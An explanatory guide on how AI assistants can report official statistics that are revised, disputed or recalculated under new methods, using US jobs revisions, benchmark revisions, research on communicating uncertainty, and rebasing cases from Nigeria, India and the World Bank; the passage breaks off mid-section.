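# How AI assistants should handle revised, disputed or methodologically changed official statistics

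## Why do official figures change after they are published?

Official statistics are the numbers that government agencies publish about a country's economy and people, such as how many jobs employers added, how fast prices rose or how many households live in poverty. For many of these numbers, agencies publish a first estimate within weeks and replace it as more information arrives. Occasionally an agency also changes its method and recalculates years of history. People also publicly dispute whether some figures are sound or honest. When somebody asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for "the" growth figure, the agency may have published several.

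### One month, three numbers

The official estimate of US job growth in September 2026, for example, changed twice after it was published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the US Labor Department, estimates every month how many jobs employers outside farming added or cut. On 2 October it put September's gain at 29,000 (Brown and Irwin, *U.S. adds 29,000 jobs in September, unemployment edges up*, 2026). It raised the figure to 60,000 on 6 November (24/7 Wall St., *October Jobs Report*, 2026), then cut it to 3,000 on 4 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000*, 2026).

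The same three releases also carried first figures for October, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and for November, in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026):

| Release date | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2026 | +29,000 | | |
| 6 November 2026 | +60,000 | +165,000 | |
| 4 December 2026 | +3,000 | +144,000 | −6,000 |

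In the table, September 2026 is the *reference period*, the month, quarter or year that a figure describes, regardless of when the agency publishes it. The 29,000 is the *first print*, the first value published for that period. A *revision* is a later value minus an earlier one for the same period, so September's revisions were +31,000 in November and −57,000 in December. A *vintage* is the latest published version of a figure or series on a given date, and each row of the table belongs to a different vintage. The *as-of date* is the date whose vintage an answer should use. For example, an account of what the Federal Reserve knew in mid-November about September hiring should use 60,000, while the best estimate as of 5 December is 3,000.

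Adding up figures from different rows can be misleading. The first published figures for the three months total 188,000 jobs and the bottom row totals 141,000, but only the bottom row shows the Bureau's estimates for the whole autumn at a single point in time. Releases also revise earlier months. According to Brown and Irwin, the October release took 60,000 jobs off July and August combined. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US employers added a surprising 165,000 jobs in October* that the November release then added 84,000 to August and September.

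These revisions are large compared with the monthly job gains but small compared with total employment, which is what the Bureau is measuring. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, describes a monthly change as the difference between two snapshots of roughly 160 million workers each. The likely error depends on that total, so it is larger relative to the monthly change when growth is slow. December's revision of 57,000 was less than 0.04% of all jobs but 95% of the previously reported September gain. The revisions also affected commentary. On 6 November, 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the rise to 60,000 undercut talk of collapsing hiring, but four weeks later the September gain had been revised to nearly zero.

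### Better information about the same thing

*Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, a paper by Bureau staff members Manning and Mance, attributes the monthly revisions to late or corrected answers from employers and to recalculated seasonal adjustment.

One reason official figures change is that some answers arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. It generally has 9 to 16 days to collect replies before it starts processing them. An employer with a long pay period may not have closed its books by then, and some large firms that report centrally miss the deadline. The Bureau keeps collecting replies for six more weeks and uses them in a second and a third estimate. In *Why are there revisions to the jobs numbers?* (2013), Thomas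 Nardone, Kenneth Robertson and Julie Hatch Maxfield of the Bureau reported that in 2012 it had collected 73.1% of reports on average by the first release and 94.6% by the third. Manning and Mance write that response rates have fallen in the 2020s.

For its first estimate, the Bureau generally assumes that employers who have not yet answered resemble those who have. Suppose firms employing 73% of sampled workers answer in time and report job growth of 0.1%. Scaled up to 160 million jobs, that is a gain of 160,000. If the late firms then report no growth, average growth falls to 0.073% and the estimate falls to about 117,000. The real calculation is more complicated, but a downward revision of this kind means late responders did worse than prompt ones.

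Seasonal adjustment is a less visible cause of revisions. Employers shed millions of jobs every January as holiday work ends, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics subtracts the usual seasonal pattern so that months can be compared. The adjustment can be much larger than the change that remains. According to the Bureau's table of successive estimates, the first estimate for January 2026 showed payrolls falling by 2,649,000 before adjustment and rising by 130,000 after it. The Bureau recalculates the seasonal pattern every month with the newest data, so an adjusted figure for a past month can change even if no employer changes an answer.

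The same table lets us separate the two effects. Between the first and third estimates for May 2025, the adjusted gain fell by 120,000, from 139,000 to 19,000. The unadjusted gain fell by only 23,000, from 726,000 to 703,000, so the other 97,000 came from the adjustment. For June 2025, the adjustment made the revision smaller, as the unadjusted figure fell by 191,000 and the adjusted figure by 160,000.

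After the third estimate, the Bureau does not revise a month's figure again until the annual *benchmark revision*, when a fuller count replaces the survey-based estimate. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) dates the practice to 1935. The revision is needed because the survey's sample covers only about a third of payroll employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey*, and because the Bureau learns of business openings and closings late. A new firm reaches the list from which the Bureau draws its sample 7 to 9 months after the reference month, and Manning and Mance say that collecting data from it takes at least a year. A firm that has shut down is unlikely to respond, and at first the Bureau may be unable to tell it from one that is slow to respond. In the meantime, the Bureau uses models to account for these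 openings and closings.

The fuller count comes mainly from the unemployment insurance tax reports that nearly all employers must file. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical information* defines the benchmark revision as the difference between that count for March and the survey's estimate for March. It also says the Bureau publishes the revision each February with the first January figures. So the 3,000 for September 2026 may well change again. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated page that copies the Bureau's calendar, gives 5 February 2027 as the release date for the next January figures.

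The benchmark also contains errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Benchmark Article* describes the revision as a gap between "two independently derived employment counts, each subject to its own error sources." The tax reports behind the benchmark contain mistakes, though they leave out far fewer employers than the survey does.

### Changes to the thing measured

Late replies, seasonal factors and benchmarks all improve an estimate of one unchanged quantity. An agency can also alter the quantity.

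One reason published figures change is that statisticians update the weights used to calculate them. To add together goods as different as bread and computers, they weight each quantity by its price in a base year. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves in each of two years, while its output of computers rises from 10 to 20. At the prices of an old base year, 1 for a loaf and 10 for a computer, total output rises from 200 to 300, or 50%. At the prices of a newer base year, when a loaf still costs 1 but a computer costs only 2, it rises from 120 to 140, or about 17%. The growth rate changes even though the quantities are the same. *Rebasing* means recalculating a series with a new base year, and usually with new weights and sources as well, and it can change growth rates for years whose figures seemed settled.

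Definitions and coverage change too. The US payroll count, for example, leaves out farm employees. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics started including them, the total would jump that month even if nobody had been hired. This would create a *break*, a point in a series where the method, definition or coverage changes, so that values before and after it are not directly comparable. Agencies sometimes remove a break by recalculating earlier years on the new basis, but they don't always have the old data they need to do so.

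Figures also change because of mistakes. An employer may report the wrong headcount and later correct it, which Manning and Mance count among the ordinary causes of revision. An agency may also find a fault in its own processing, such as a misread file or a misplaced decimal, and reissue the figure. In a column of numbers this looks the same as a revision for late replies, so readers can tell the two apart only if the agency publishes a notice. The difference matters to anyone quoting the old value, because a figure with a misplaced decimal was never a reasonable estimate, unlike September's 29,000, which was based on the replies in hand on 2 October.

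### Why agencies do not wait

Agencies could avoid many revisions by publishing later, but US policy is to publish quickly because users want recent figures. Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, a White House budget office rule that Manning and Mance cite, says the interval between the reference period and publication should be "as short as practicable." For example, the Federal Reserve was due to meet on 8 and 9 December 2026, and if it had only employers' tax records to rely on, its latest employment figures would have been from the spring.

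First estimates are also fairly accurate on average. Nardone and his colleagues found that the average monthly job gain in 2012 was 142,000 by the first estimates and 165,000 by the third. They acknowledge that single months can be much further off, as in November 2012, when the figure rose from 146,000 to 247,000. Waiting a month for the second estimate does not always help. For September 2026, the second estimate was further from the third than the first had been.

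Manning and Mance call the refinement process a strength of the survey. Their argument is sound, even though they work for the agency and would be expected to defend it. In early October, a reader can have a rough number or none, and the rough number does little harm if the reader knows it is rough. An assistant that passes on the number without saying it is rough takes that protection away.

### Three situations for an assistant

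The simplest case is a *routine revision*. A user asks on 5 December 2026 how many jobs the US added in September, and the assistant replies "60,000." That was the current figure two days earlier, but it has since been revised to 3,000. The user sees the new figure in a newspaper and concludes that either the assistant or the newspaper made its number up. Answering only "3,000" would be correct, but it would similarly confuse a user who remembers the October headlines.

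After a *change of method*, an assistant can read the published figures correctly and still give a false answer. Suppose the Bureau adds a million farm employees to its count, and a user asks how many jobs the economy gained that year. The assistant subtracts one December total from the next and replies "1.2 million." Both totals are accurate, but like-for-like growth was 200,000. The user needed a warning about the break, or a series that someone had already spliced. Splicing joins the old and new figures, usually by scaling the old ones to match the new where the two overlap.

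A *dispute* is a different problem because the user may not be asking for a number. In its release of 1 August 2025, the Bureau cut its estimates for May and June by 125,000 and 133,000, a total of 258,000. President Trump called the numbers rigged and dismissed the Bureau's commissioner the same day. If a user asks whether the June 2025 figure can be trusted and the assistant replies "14,000," it has given the value published in that release but hasn't answered the question. The user wants to know who objects, on what evidence, and how the agency arrived at the figure. Disputes and revisions can also overlap. These cuts came through the Bureau's usual monthly process, and within hours they led to a dispute about honesty.

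### Where the old figures are kept

Agencies' main web pages generally show only the latest vintage of a figure, while a *revision archive* keeps every vintage. The best known is ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs. It stores a version of a series for each date on which the published values changed, so a user can pick a past date and download the series as it stood then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps its own vintage tables for payrolls, with reference months for total employment going back to January 1939. *Comparing with the original*, an article in the Bureau's *Monthly Labor Review*, calls the layout a revisions triangle, in which each row is a publication date and each column a reference month, so reading down a column gives the history of one month's figure. The table of autumn 2026 figures above is the corner of such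 a triangle. Archives have gaps. For October 2025, when a federal shutdown interrupted the Bureau's work, its list of successive estimates starts with the second estimate because there is no first. Archives also seldom record why a figure changed, so a user must look elsewhere to learn whether the cause was late replies, a new definition or a mistake. But they show which number was the published one on any given date, and researchers can use that to build tests of an assistant's answers.

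## How should an assistant report a figure that has been, or will be, revised?

How much an assistant should say about revisions depends on how large they are, which can be measured using revision archives. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) used ALFRED to count how often the value for each month or quarter since 2000 had changed. The averages were 12.9 for US payrolls, 10.3 for gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), 5.0 for the consumer price index (CPI) and 1.9 for the unemployment rate. These counts seem to include the first publication, because the gap between two market interest rates, which nobody revises, has a count of 1.00. If so, a typical payroll figure changes about 12 times after it is first published.

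Frequent revisions can be small. About 97% of CPI values changed at least once, but the revisions to annual inflation had a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of only 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was under 0.4 points. For annual payroll growth, the standard deviation was 0.4 points, which is more than 600,000 jobs at today's level of employment. An assistant can therefore usually quote annual CPI inflation without mentioning revisions, but it needs to be more careful with annual job growth.

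### A 15-point revision that probably never happened

For annual GDP growth, Agyekum and Obese report a standard deviation of 4.5 points and a largest revision of 15.1 points, which they link to a 2023 update of the national accounts. If these figures were right, first estimates of growth would be close to useless, since the US economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. Well-known revisions are far smaller. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (Kuang, 2026) cites a 2011 update that deepened the estimated contraction of 2007–2009 from 4.1% to 5.1%.

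A change of unit explains the 15 points better. Agencies state "real" GDP in the prices of a reference year, so that inflation does not count as growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2009), which compiles US GDP, used 2000 dollars in its release for the first quarter of 2009. In a technical note that spring, it announced a move to 2005 dollars, which it used in its release for the first quarter of 2010. US prices rose by roughly an eighth between 2000 and 2005, so the figure for the same output is about an eighth larger in 2005 dollars. Suppose the economy grew by 2% over the year. Dividing the first published level for 2010 by the first published level for 2009 gives 1.02 × 1.125, or growth of about 15%. A later calculation in one set of prices gives 2%, which looks like a downward revision of 13 points.

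The direction of the reported revisions fits this explanation. Moving the reference year forward raises the level of real GDP but lowers a price index, because the index equals 100 in a later year. The mistake should therefore produce negative revisions to GDP growth and positive revisions to inflation. Agyekum and Obese report an average revision of −1.8 points for GDP growth. For inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, the average revision is +1.4 points and the largest is 11.1. The CPI's base period did not change, and there is no similar pattern in its revisions.

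The paper states that it uses annual growth rates to avoid jumps between base years, but this works only if both levels in each calculation come from the same vintage. The 15.1-point figure is almost certainly an artefact, though only a recalculation from single vintages would confirm this. Its size also points to 2009 rather than 2023, since prices rose by only about 8% between 2012 and 2017, the reference years before and after the 2023 update. The payroll figure of 0.4 points may also be somewhat too high, because each benchmark revision shifts the level.

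An assistant should calculate a growth rate from figures in the same vintage of the data. It could easily mix vintages by taking last year's GDP from an old news article and this year's from the agency's website.

### What a benchmark revision does to a year of job figures

The largest regular changes to US job figures come from the annual benchmark revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a preliminary estimate of this revision late each summer, some months before the final figure. The National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Job Gains Revised Down by Nearly 1 Million* (2025) gives the preliminary figure for March 2024. The other figures below come from the Bureau's releases: *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), the jobs report of February 2026,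 and *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026).

| Benchmark month | Preliminary, not seasonally adjusted | Final, not seasonally adjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | due February 2027 | due February 2027 |

People often mix the last two columns. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) compares a revision of 898,000 for 2025 with one of 598,000 for 2024, although only the 2025 figure is seasonally adjusted. The unadjusted figures are 862,000 for 2025 and 598,000 for 2024, and the seasonally adjusted figures are 898,000 and 589,000. The preliminary figures are unadjusted, so they should be compared with the unadjusted final figures. The preliminary figures overstated the downward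 revision by 220,000 jobs in 2024 and by 49,000 in 2025. The economist Guy Berger expected an error in the same direction for 2026 because later corrections to the tax-based count usually raise it (*The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, 2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) does not update its official estimates when it publishes the preliminary figure, so in December 2026 the published job counts still do not include the −79,000. An assistant may mention the coming revision, but it should not subtract 79,000 from the series and present the result as the official number.

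The 2025 revision was large by past standards. It was 0.5% of employment, while revisions over the previous ten years averaged 0.2% regardless of direction, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Baker notes that the largest revisions have usually come at economic turning points, such as the cut of 902,000 in 2009 and the addition of 752,000 in 2006.

The fuller count replaces only the March level, so the Bureau adjusts the months since the previous March with a linear "wedge-back" procedure, which assumes that the error built up at a steady rate. In the 2024 benchmark, the unadjusted level for March 2024 fell by 598,000. One-twelfth of that is about 50,000, so each month's job gain fell by about 50,000, and the level fell by about 50,000 for April 2023, 150,000 for June and 300,000 for September.

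For the nine months after March, the Bureau keeps the monthly changes its survey measured and applies them to the new, lower level. It also replaces its model forecasts of business openings and closings. In all, 21 months of unadjusted figures change.

The procedure assumes that the survey's error built up evenly over the year, and it spreads the error that way even if most of it arose in one quarter. The revised total for the twelve months to March is based on a nearly complete count, but the revised gain for a single month, such as the previous October, depends partly on that assumption. An assistant explaining such a revision can therefore be more confident about the annual total than about any single month.

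Seasonally adjusted figures change less evenly, because the Bureau recalculates five years of seasonal adjustments at the same time. In February 2026 it lowered the figures for January, February and March 2025 by 159,000, 60,000 and 53,000 respectively. January went from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000.

The headline number of −898,000 is also easy to misread. It is the error in the level of employment as of March 2025, most of which had built up during 2024. The revision lowered job growth during calendar 2025 by 403,000, from 584,000 to 181,000. Of that reduction, 272,000 was in the first three months and 131,000 in the rest of the year. If a user asks how many jobs the revision took off 2025, the assistant should answer 403,000.

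### Can anyone predict a revision?

If revisions followed a pattern, an assistant could warn users which way a new figure was likely to move. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro set out the standard way to think about this in *News or Noise* (1986), a study of US output figures. If A is the first estimate and B is a later one, the revision is D = B − A.

Under the *news* model, the agency makes the best possible use of what it knows when it publishes the first estimate, A. The revision, D, reflects only information that arrived afterwards. D averages zero whatever the value of A, so A does not help predict D. Later estimates vary more than first estimates because they contain everything in A plus the new information.

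Under the *noise* model, the first estimate equals the later estimate plus a random measurement error. An unusually high first estimate probably contains a positive error, which the revision removes. High first estimates therefore tend to be revised down and low ones up, so the first estimate helps predict the revision. First estimates also vary more than later ones because they include this error.

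Suppose monthly job gains average 100,000, with a standard deviation of 80,000, and first estimates add an error with a standard deviation of 60,000. The share of a first estimate's deviation from the average that is expected to remain after revision is the variance of the true gains divided by the variance of the first estimates, or 80² / (80² + 60²) = 0.64. If the first estimate is 200,000, which is 100,000 above average, the best guess of the later value is 164,000. If the revisions were pure news, meaning the first estimate couldn't help predict them, the best guess would still be 200,000.

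If revisions are news, a user can treat the first estimate as the best available, even if revisions are often large, but if they are noise, the user should discount an extreme first estimate. An assistant could say that unusually high first estimates of a series have tended to be revised down, if an archive shows this. It should still give the agency's number as the official figure, not its own discounted version.

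Anyone with a revision archive can check which model fits better by regressing D on A. A slope near zero fits news, and a clearly negative slope fits noise. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product, a close relative of GDP, behaved mostly like news. Other series often mix the two. Sampling error in an early survey estimate behaves like noise, while a surprise in data the agency had to forecast behaves like news.

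A series can also be biased, meaning that its revisions tend to go in one direction. To check for this, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two averages for its monthly revisions. The mean absolute revision measures their average size, ignoring direction, while the mean revision keeps the signs and so is near zero if upward and downward revisions cancel out. For the Bureau's unadjusted benchmark revisions from 2014 to 2024, the mean absolute revision is about 216,000 jobs and the mean revision is about −88,000, with eight of the eleven revisions negative. The Bureau may therefore tend to overestimate job growth, but eleven revisions are a small sample, and the cut of 598,000 in 2024 accounts for much of the mean revision.

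Forecasters had trouble with the next revision even though they had good information. By late August 2026, the tax-based count was available for three of the four quarters the benchmark would cover, and it suggested that the survey had counted too few jobs. Berger expected a small upward revision but said a small downward one was possible. *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人，远低于市场预期，劳动力市场降温幅度有限* (李, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the median forecast of 20 economists as an addition of 183,000, with a range from −100,000 to +350,000. The preliminary revision was −79,000. Someone who had expected a third huge cut in a row would have been further off. An assistant should therefore be slow to tell users that "these figures always get revised down."

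B is also an estimate. In the 2025 preliminary release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics named two likely reasons for the overestimate. Businesses had reported fewer employees on their tax forms than to the survey, and businesses that didn't respond to the survey had fewer employees on their tax forms than those that did. Berger points out that when a firm gives two different headcounts, nobody knows for certain which is right. It is therefore safer for an assistant to write "the Bureau now estimates" than "the real number was."

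### When the first figure is not out yet

Users also ask about figures that no agency has published yet, such as next month's inflation rate. For these, Kuang's framework adds a forecast, m, of the first release. The forecast error is E = A − m, so the later value is B = m + E + D. If a forecaster had expected 50,000 new jobs for September 2026, for example, the first print of 29,000 would give E = −21,000, and the third estimate of 3,000 would give D = −26,000. The forecast would have missed the third estimate by 47,000, with more than half of that due to revisions after the first release.

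Separating forecast errors from revisions lets a forecaster use more history, because archives hold first and later releases for many periods for which nobody saved a forecast. In Kuang's application to PCE inflation, 258 past revisions and 53 past forecast errors were available at a typical forecast date, but only 49 periods had both. The method uses all 258 revisions to estimate how revisions depend on the first release and the calendar month, then combines that estimate with the forecast errors.

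Kuang tested the new method on four US inflation series against an established model of successive releases. When the new method gave more weight to recent data, its ranges contained the later value in 124 of 134 cases, the same number as the established model's, and were 34–36% narrower. So an assistant with access to an archive could attach a useful range to a forecast. The test covers only inflation, where revisions are modest, and the method assumes that past revision patterns still hold.

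Kuang also shows how much a stated probability can depend on an unchecked assumption. If E and D tend to have the same sign, they reinforce each other, and B is more uncertain than if they were unrelated. In one of his examples, a forecast points to slowing inflation. The probability that later data confirm the slowdown is about 96% if the two errors are independent and just under 90% if they are strongly related. With no assumption about how they are related, the evidence shows only that the probability is at least 77%. An assistant that says "95% likely" about a figure still open to revision has probably assumed that the errors are independent.

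### Which version answers the question

The right vintage depends on the as-of date, and the user's purpose decides that date.

The US payroll figure for June 2025 is a good example because it changed so much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first announced a gain of 147,000 jobs on 3 July 2025 and cut it to 14,000 on 1 August. The figure was a loss of 13,000 just before the February 2026 benchmark revision and has been a loss of 20,000 since then.

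Most users want to know what happened in the economy, so they need the latest value. If a user asks how many jobs the US added in June 2025, a good answer is: "The US lost about 20,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest estimate, from February 2026. The Bureau first reported a gain of 147,000."

Other users are judging a past decision or statement, so their as-of date is the day it was made. Suppose a user asks whether the Federal Reserve ignored falling employment when it left interest rates unchanged on 30 July 2025. An assistant could answer: "At the time, the published figure for June was a gain of 147,000 jobs. The Bureau cut it to 14,000 two days later and now estimates a loss of 20,000. Officials had other information about the labour market, but the June payroll figure did not yet show a loss." An answer that gave only −20,000 would imply that officials had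 ignored a loss that had not yet been published.

The rule also applies to people who quote old numbers, so an assistant checking a claim should look at the date of the statement as well as the month it describes. A politician who cited 147,000 in July 2025 was quoting the official figure correctly, but the figure has since been revised, so it would be wrong to cite it in December 2026 as evidence of strong hiring.

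A few questions are about the announcement itself, such as whether a jobs report beat expectations. The answer depends on the first published figure, because that is the number forecasters tried to predict and traders reacted to. An assistant could say, "The Bureau announced a gain of 147,000 jobs for June on 3 July 2025. It has since revised that to a loss of 20,000." The first published figure isn't always the one that was current on a given past date. By mid-August 2025 the Bureau had revised the June figure to 14,000, but markets had reacted in July to 147,000.

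If the purpose is unclear, the best default is to give the latest value and the date of the estimate. Asking users which vintage they want would be tiresome for an ordinary question, and most people have never heard "vintage" used in this sense.

### How people react to stated uncertainty

Agencies and journalists have long worried that admitting uncertainty makes people trust a number less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this on 5,780 people in total. One ran on the BBC News website. Participants read short texts containing a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Some saw the figure alone, others saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower.

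People who read that figures were uncertain regarded them as less certain, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. This is a reason for an assistant to write "147,000 at first, 14,000 a month later" rather than "this figure may be subject to revision," which is worse for trust and tells the reader less.

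Ana Beatriz Galvão and James Mitchell studied revisions more directly in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, a two-wave online experiment with the British public. They showed a control group the headline estimate of UK GDP growth as the statistical office presents it. Other groups also saw the estimate's uncertainty, described in words or shown as an interval, a shaded strip or a bell curve. Most people already understood that GDP figures are uncertain. The extra information made them less likely to take the estimate at face value but did not reduce their trust in it. Numbers and charts worked especially well, because they brought people's guesses about the size of the likely error closer to each other and to the statistical evidence.

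Neither study tested a conversation with an AI assistant. Users ask an assistant follow-up questions and may read dozens of its answers in a week, so a caveat that did no harm when read once in an experiment could irritate them or go unnoticed by the twentieth time. The studies also measured trust and understanding but not whether people made better decisions. They are still good evidence against hiding revisions for fear of losing trust.

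The economist Charles Manski argues that hiding uncertainty does harm. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015), he criticises agencies for publishing single numbers with little indication of their possible error. Some users then assume the error is small, and others have to guess its size. Elsewhere he uses the term "incredible certitude" for presenting weakly supported numbers as exact.

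Manski also separates the kinds of uncertainty that a revision can and cannot remove. Late replies cause *transitory* uncertainty, which fades as the replies arrive. Firms that never answer cause *permanent* uncertainty, which waiting does not resolve. Unclear concepts cause *conceptual* uncertainty, for instance about what seasonal adjustment should remove. A "final" figure is at most free of the transitory kind. If no further routine revision is due before February, it is more accurate for an assistant to say that than to call the figure "final".

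### When a revision is worth mentioning

One objection is that caveats make the answer harder to find. Nearly every payroll and GDP figure changes at some point, so an assistant that mentioned every revision would do so in nearly every answer about them. Users would learn to skip those sentences, including the ones that mattered. Galvão and Mitchell's finding supports this objection, because people who already know that GDP figures are uncertain gain little from hearing it again.

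An assistant should mention a revision if it is material, meaning that it changes the sign of the figure, a ranking the user asked about, or the conclusion the user would draw. Otherwise, it is enough to date the estimate with a short phrase such as "as of the December release".

The first estimate of US GDP growth for the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4%, the second −1.5% and the third −1.6%, all at annual rates. Agyekum and Obese open their paper with this sequence to show how figures shift, but somebody asking whether the economy shrank that quarter doesn't need to hear about the revisions, because all three estimates were negative. An answer about the first quarter of 2014 should mention that a revision turned an apparent expansion into a contraction, a case Kuang cites.

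The benchmark revision of the 2025 payroll figures moved January from the third-best month of the year for job growth to the third-worst. April remained the best month, though its gain fell from 158,000 to 108,000. If a user asks which month was strongest, "April" is a complete answer, but if they ask about January, the assistant should mention the revision.

Whether a revision is material depends on the user's question as well as the size of the revision. Berger and Baker both argue that a small benchmark revision for March 2026 should barely change anybody's view of the US economy. Berger made the point before the figure came out, noting that unemployment had edged up from 4.18% to 4.26% over the year and that it comes from a separate survey, which the revision does not affect. The revision cut 79,000 jobs, or about 6,600 a month. According to the Wallstreetcn report, this leaves average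 growth at about 11,000 a month, so the revision removes more than a third of the published growth. But hiring had nearly stopped whether growth was 11,000 or 18,000 a month, so a user asking about the general state of the job market doesn't need to know about the revision.

Somebody asking about factories cannot ignore the revision. Baker reports that the survey showed a loss of 68,000 manufacturing jobs over the year and that the preliminary revision adds another 67,000 to that loss. In retail, the revision turns a loss of 22,000 jobs into one of about 177,000. Construction gained 38,000 jobs before the revision and 100,000 after it. The total revision is small partly because large errors in different industries cancelled out.

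To decide whether to warn about a future revision, an assistant can compare the figure's distance from the nearest important threshold with the usual size of revisions. If annual CPI inflation is 3% and the question is whether it is above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, the gap is about ten times the standard deviation of past revisions, so a warning would be unnecessary. But job growth in 2025 averaged only 15,000 a month, and a typical benchmark revision of 0.2% of employment is about 26,000 a month, enough to turn the gain into a loss. The part of the preliminary benchmark revision that covers April to December 2025 is roughly 59,000 jobs, which would cut the year's total from 181,000 to about 122,000. An assistant could say: "The US added 181,000 jobs in 2025. A revision due in February 2027 will probably lower that, but a preliminary estimate suggests it will still be a small gain."

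A weakness of the test is that the assistant must guess what the user will conclude. A trader, a historian and a student can ask the same question and care about different thresholds. If the assistant can't tell why the user is asking, it can consider only the figure's sign and any comparison in the question, and leave the rest for a follow-up.

Judging which revisions matter enough to mention also leaves room for bias. An assistant might unintentionally mention downward revisions under one president and dismiss similar ones under another as too small to matter. Developers can reduce this risk by setting thresholds in advance, for example a change of sign or a change of more than a third in a year's total, and by checking that the assistant applies them the same way whichever party the new figure helps.

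## When can figures from before and after a change of method be compared?

Giving the latest value is usually enough after a routine revision. After a change of method, part of the difference between the latest value and an older one comes from the new method, and users generally want to know only about the rest.

In each of these four cases, a simple comparison leads to a false conclusion:

| Statistic | Old method | New method | False conclusion |
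|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation in Nigeria | 34.80%, December 2024 | 24.48%, January 2025 | Inflation fell by ten points in a month |
| India's GDP at current prices | 330.7 trillion rupees, 2024–25 | 345.5 trillion rupees, 2025–26 | The economy grew by 4.5% |
| People in extreme poverty worldwide | 713 million, 2022 | 838 million, 2022 | Another 125 million people became poor |
| Population covered by US hate-crime data | 306 million, 2020 | 215 million, 2021 | Fewer recorded crimes mean less crime |

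### Nigeria's two changes in a year

Nigeria's statistics bureau moved the base year of its consumer price index from 2009 to 2024 (Creamer Media, 2025) and began to weight goods by what households spent in 2023. In *Nigeria's inflation rate falls from 34.8% to 24.48% after rebasing CPI*, Adegbesan (2025) described the result as a fall of 10.32 percentage points. The bureau pointed out that prices in general had not gone down, according to Carvalho (2025) in *Nigeria Inflation Rate Falls to 24.48% After Data Adjustment*. But prices in general rise whenever inflation is above zero, so the bureau's statement doesn't show whether inflation had slowed.

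One explanation for the drop is that food now has a smaller weight in the index. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s inflation slows in January after CPI rebasing* gives the weight as 51.8% before the change and 40.1% after it. This can explain only a small part of the drop. Food inflation was 39.84% in December 2024, so for the overall rate to be 34.80%, other prices must have been rising by about 29%. Combining the same two rates with the new food weight gives about 33.6%, only a little over a point lower. The calculation is rough because effective weights drift as prices change. But measured food inflation also fell, to 26.08% in January, and a smaller weight for food as a whole cannot cause that. The rest of the drop came from the new basket, the new base prices or a real slowdown. Separating these would require a rate for the same month under both methods.

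A year later the bureau changed the calculation again. It had set the index for December 2024 at 100, but the index for January 2025 was 110.68. That gap looks more like a fault in how the series were joined than a month's inflation, and it would have been included in the annual rate for December 2025. BusinessDay had expected a rate above 30%. Nairametrics (2026) reported that the bureau instead set the average for 2024 at 100 to avoid what it called an artificial spike. The bureau published a rate of 15.15%.

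The bureau originally put November's inflation rate at 14.45%, but on the new basis it was 17.33%. December's rate was 15.15%, which was reported as a rise in The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria’s headline inflation rises to 15.15%* and as a fall in Trust Radio's *Inflation drops to 15.15% in December*. The fall is the valid comparison because both figures are on the new basis. According to FocusEconomics' *Nigeria*, the bureau revised all the rates from January to November 2025, so the 24.48% that made headlines is also out of date.

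### A smaller Indian economy that grew faster

MoSPI's *Press Note on New Series of GDP Estimates with Base Year 2022-23* (2026), from India's statistics ministry, replaced a series with a 2011–12 base. The ministry now uses more tax records and estimates small unincorporated businesses from annual surveys, where it had previously extrapolated from indirect indicators. Its estimate for trade, hotels, transport and communication in 2024–25 fell by 24%, and its estimate for the whole economy fell by 3.8%, from 330.7 to 318.1 trillion rupees. Growth from 318.1 to 345.5 trillion is 8.6%, almost twice the 4.5% in the table. (The 2025–26 figure is an early estimate, which the ministry planned to update in May 2026.)

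The new method also changed the growth figures for recent years. Adjusted for inflation, the old series shows growth slowing from 9.2% in 2023–24 to 6.5% in 2024–25, while the new one shows 7.2% and then 7.1%. An assistant asked whether growth slowed that year should say that it barely did on the ministry's current figures, and that the earlier series showed a clear slowdown. An assistant that took 9.2% from an old article and 7.1% from the new release would report a slowdown that matches neither series.

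### A higher poverty line

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a fixed amount a day. It converts currencies at purchasing power parities, exchange rates that allow for price differences between countries. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 at 2017 prices to $3.00 at 2021 prices. Our World in Data explains that inflation accounts for only part of the increase. The Bank sets the line at the median national poverty line of low-income countries, and several of those countries had raised theirs. The new median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

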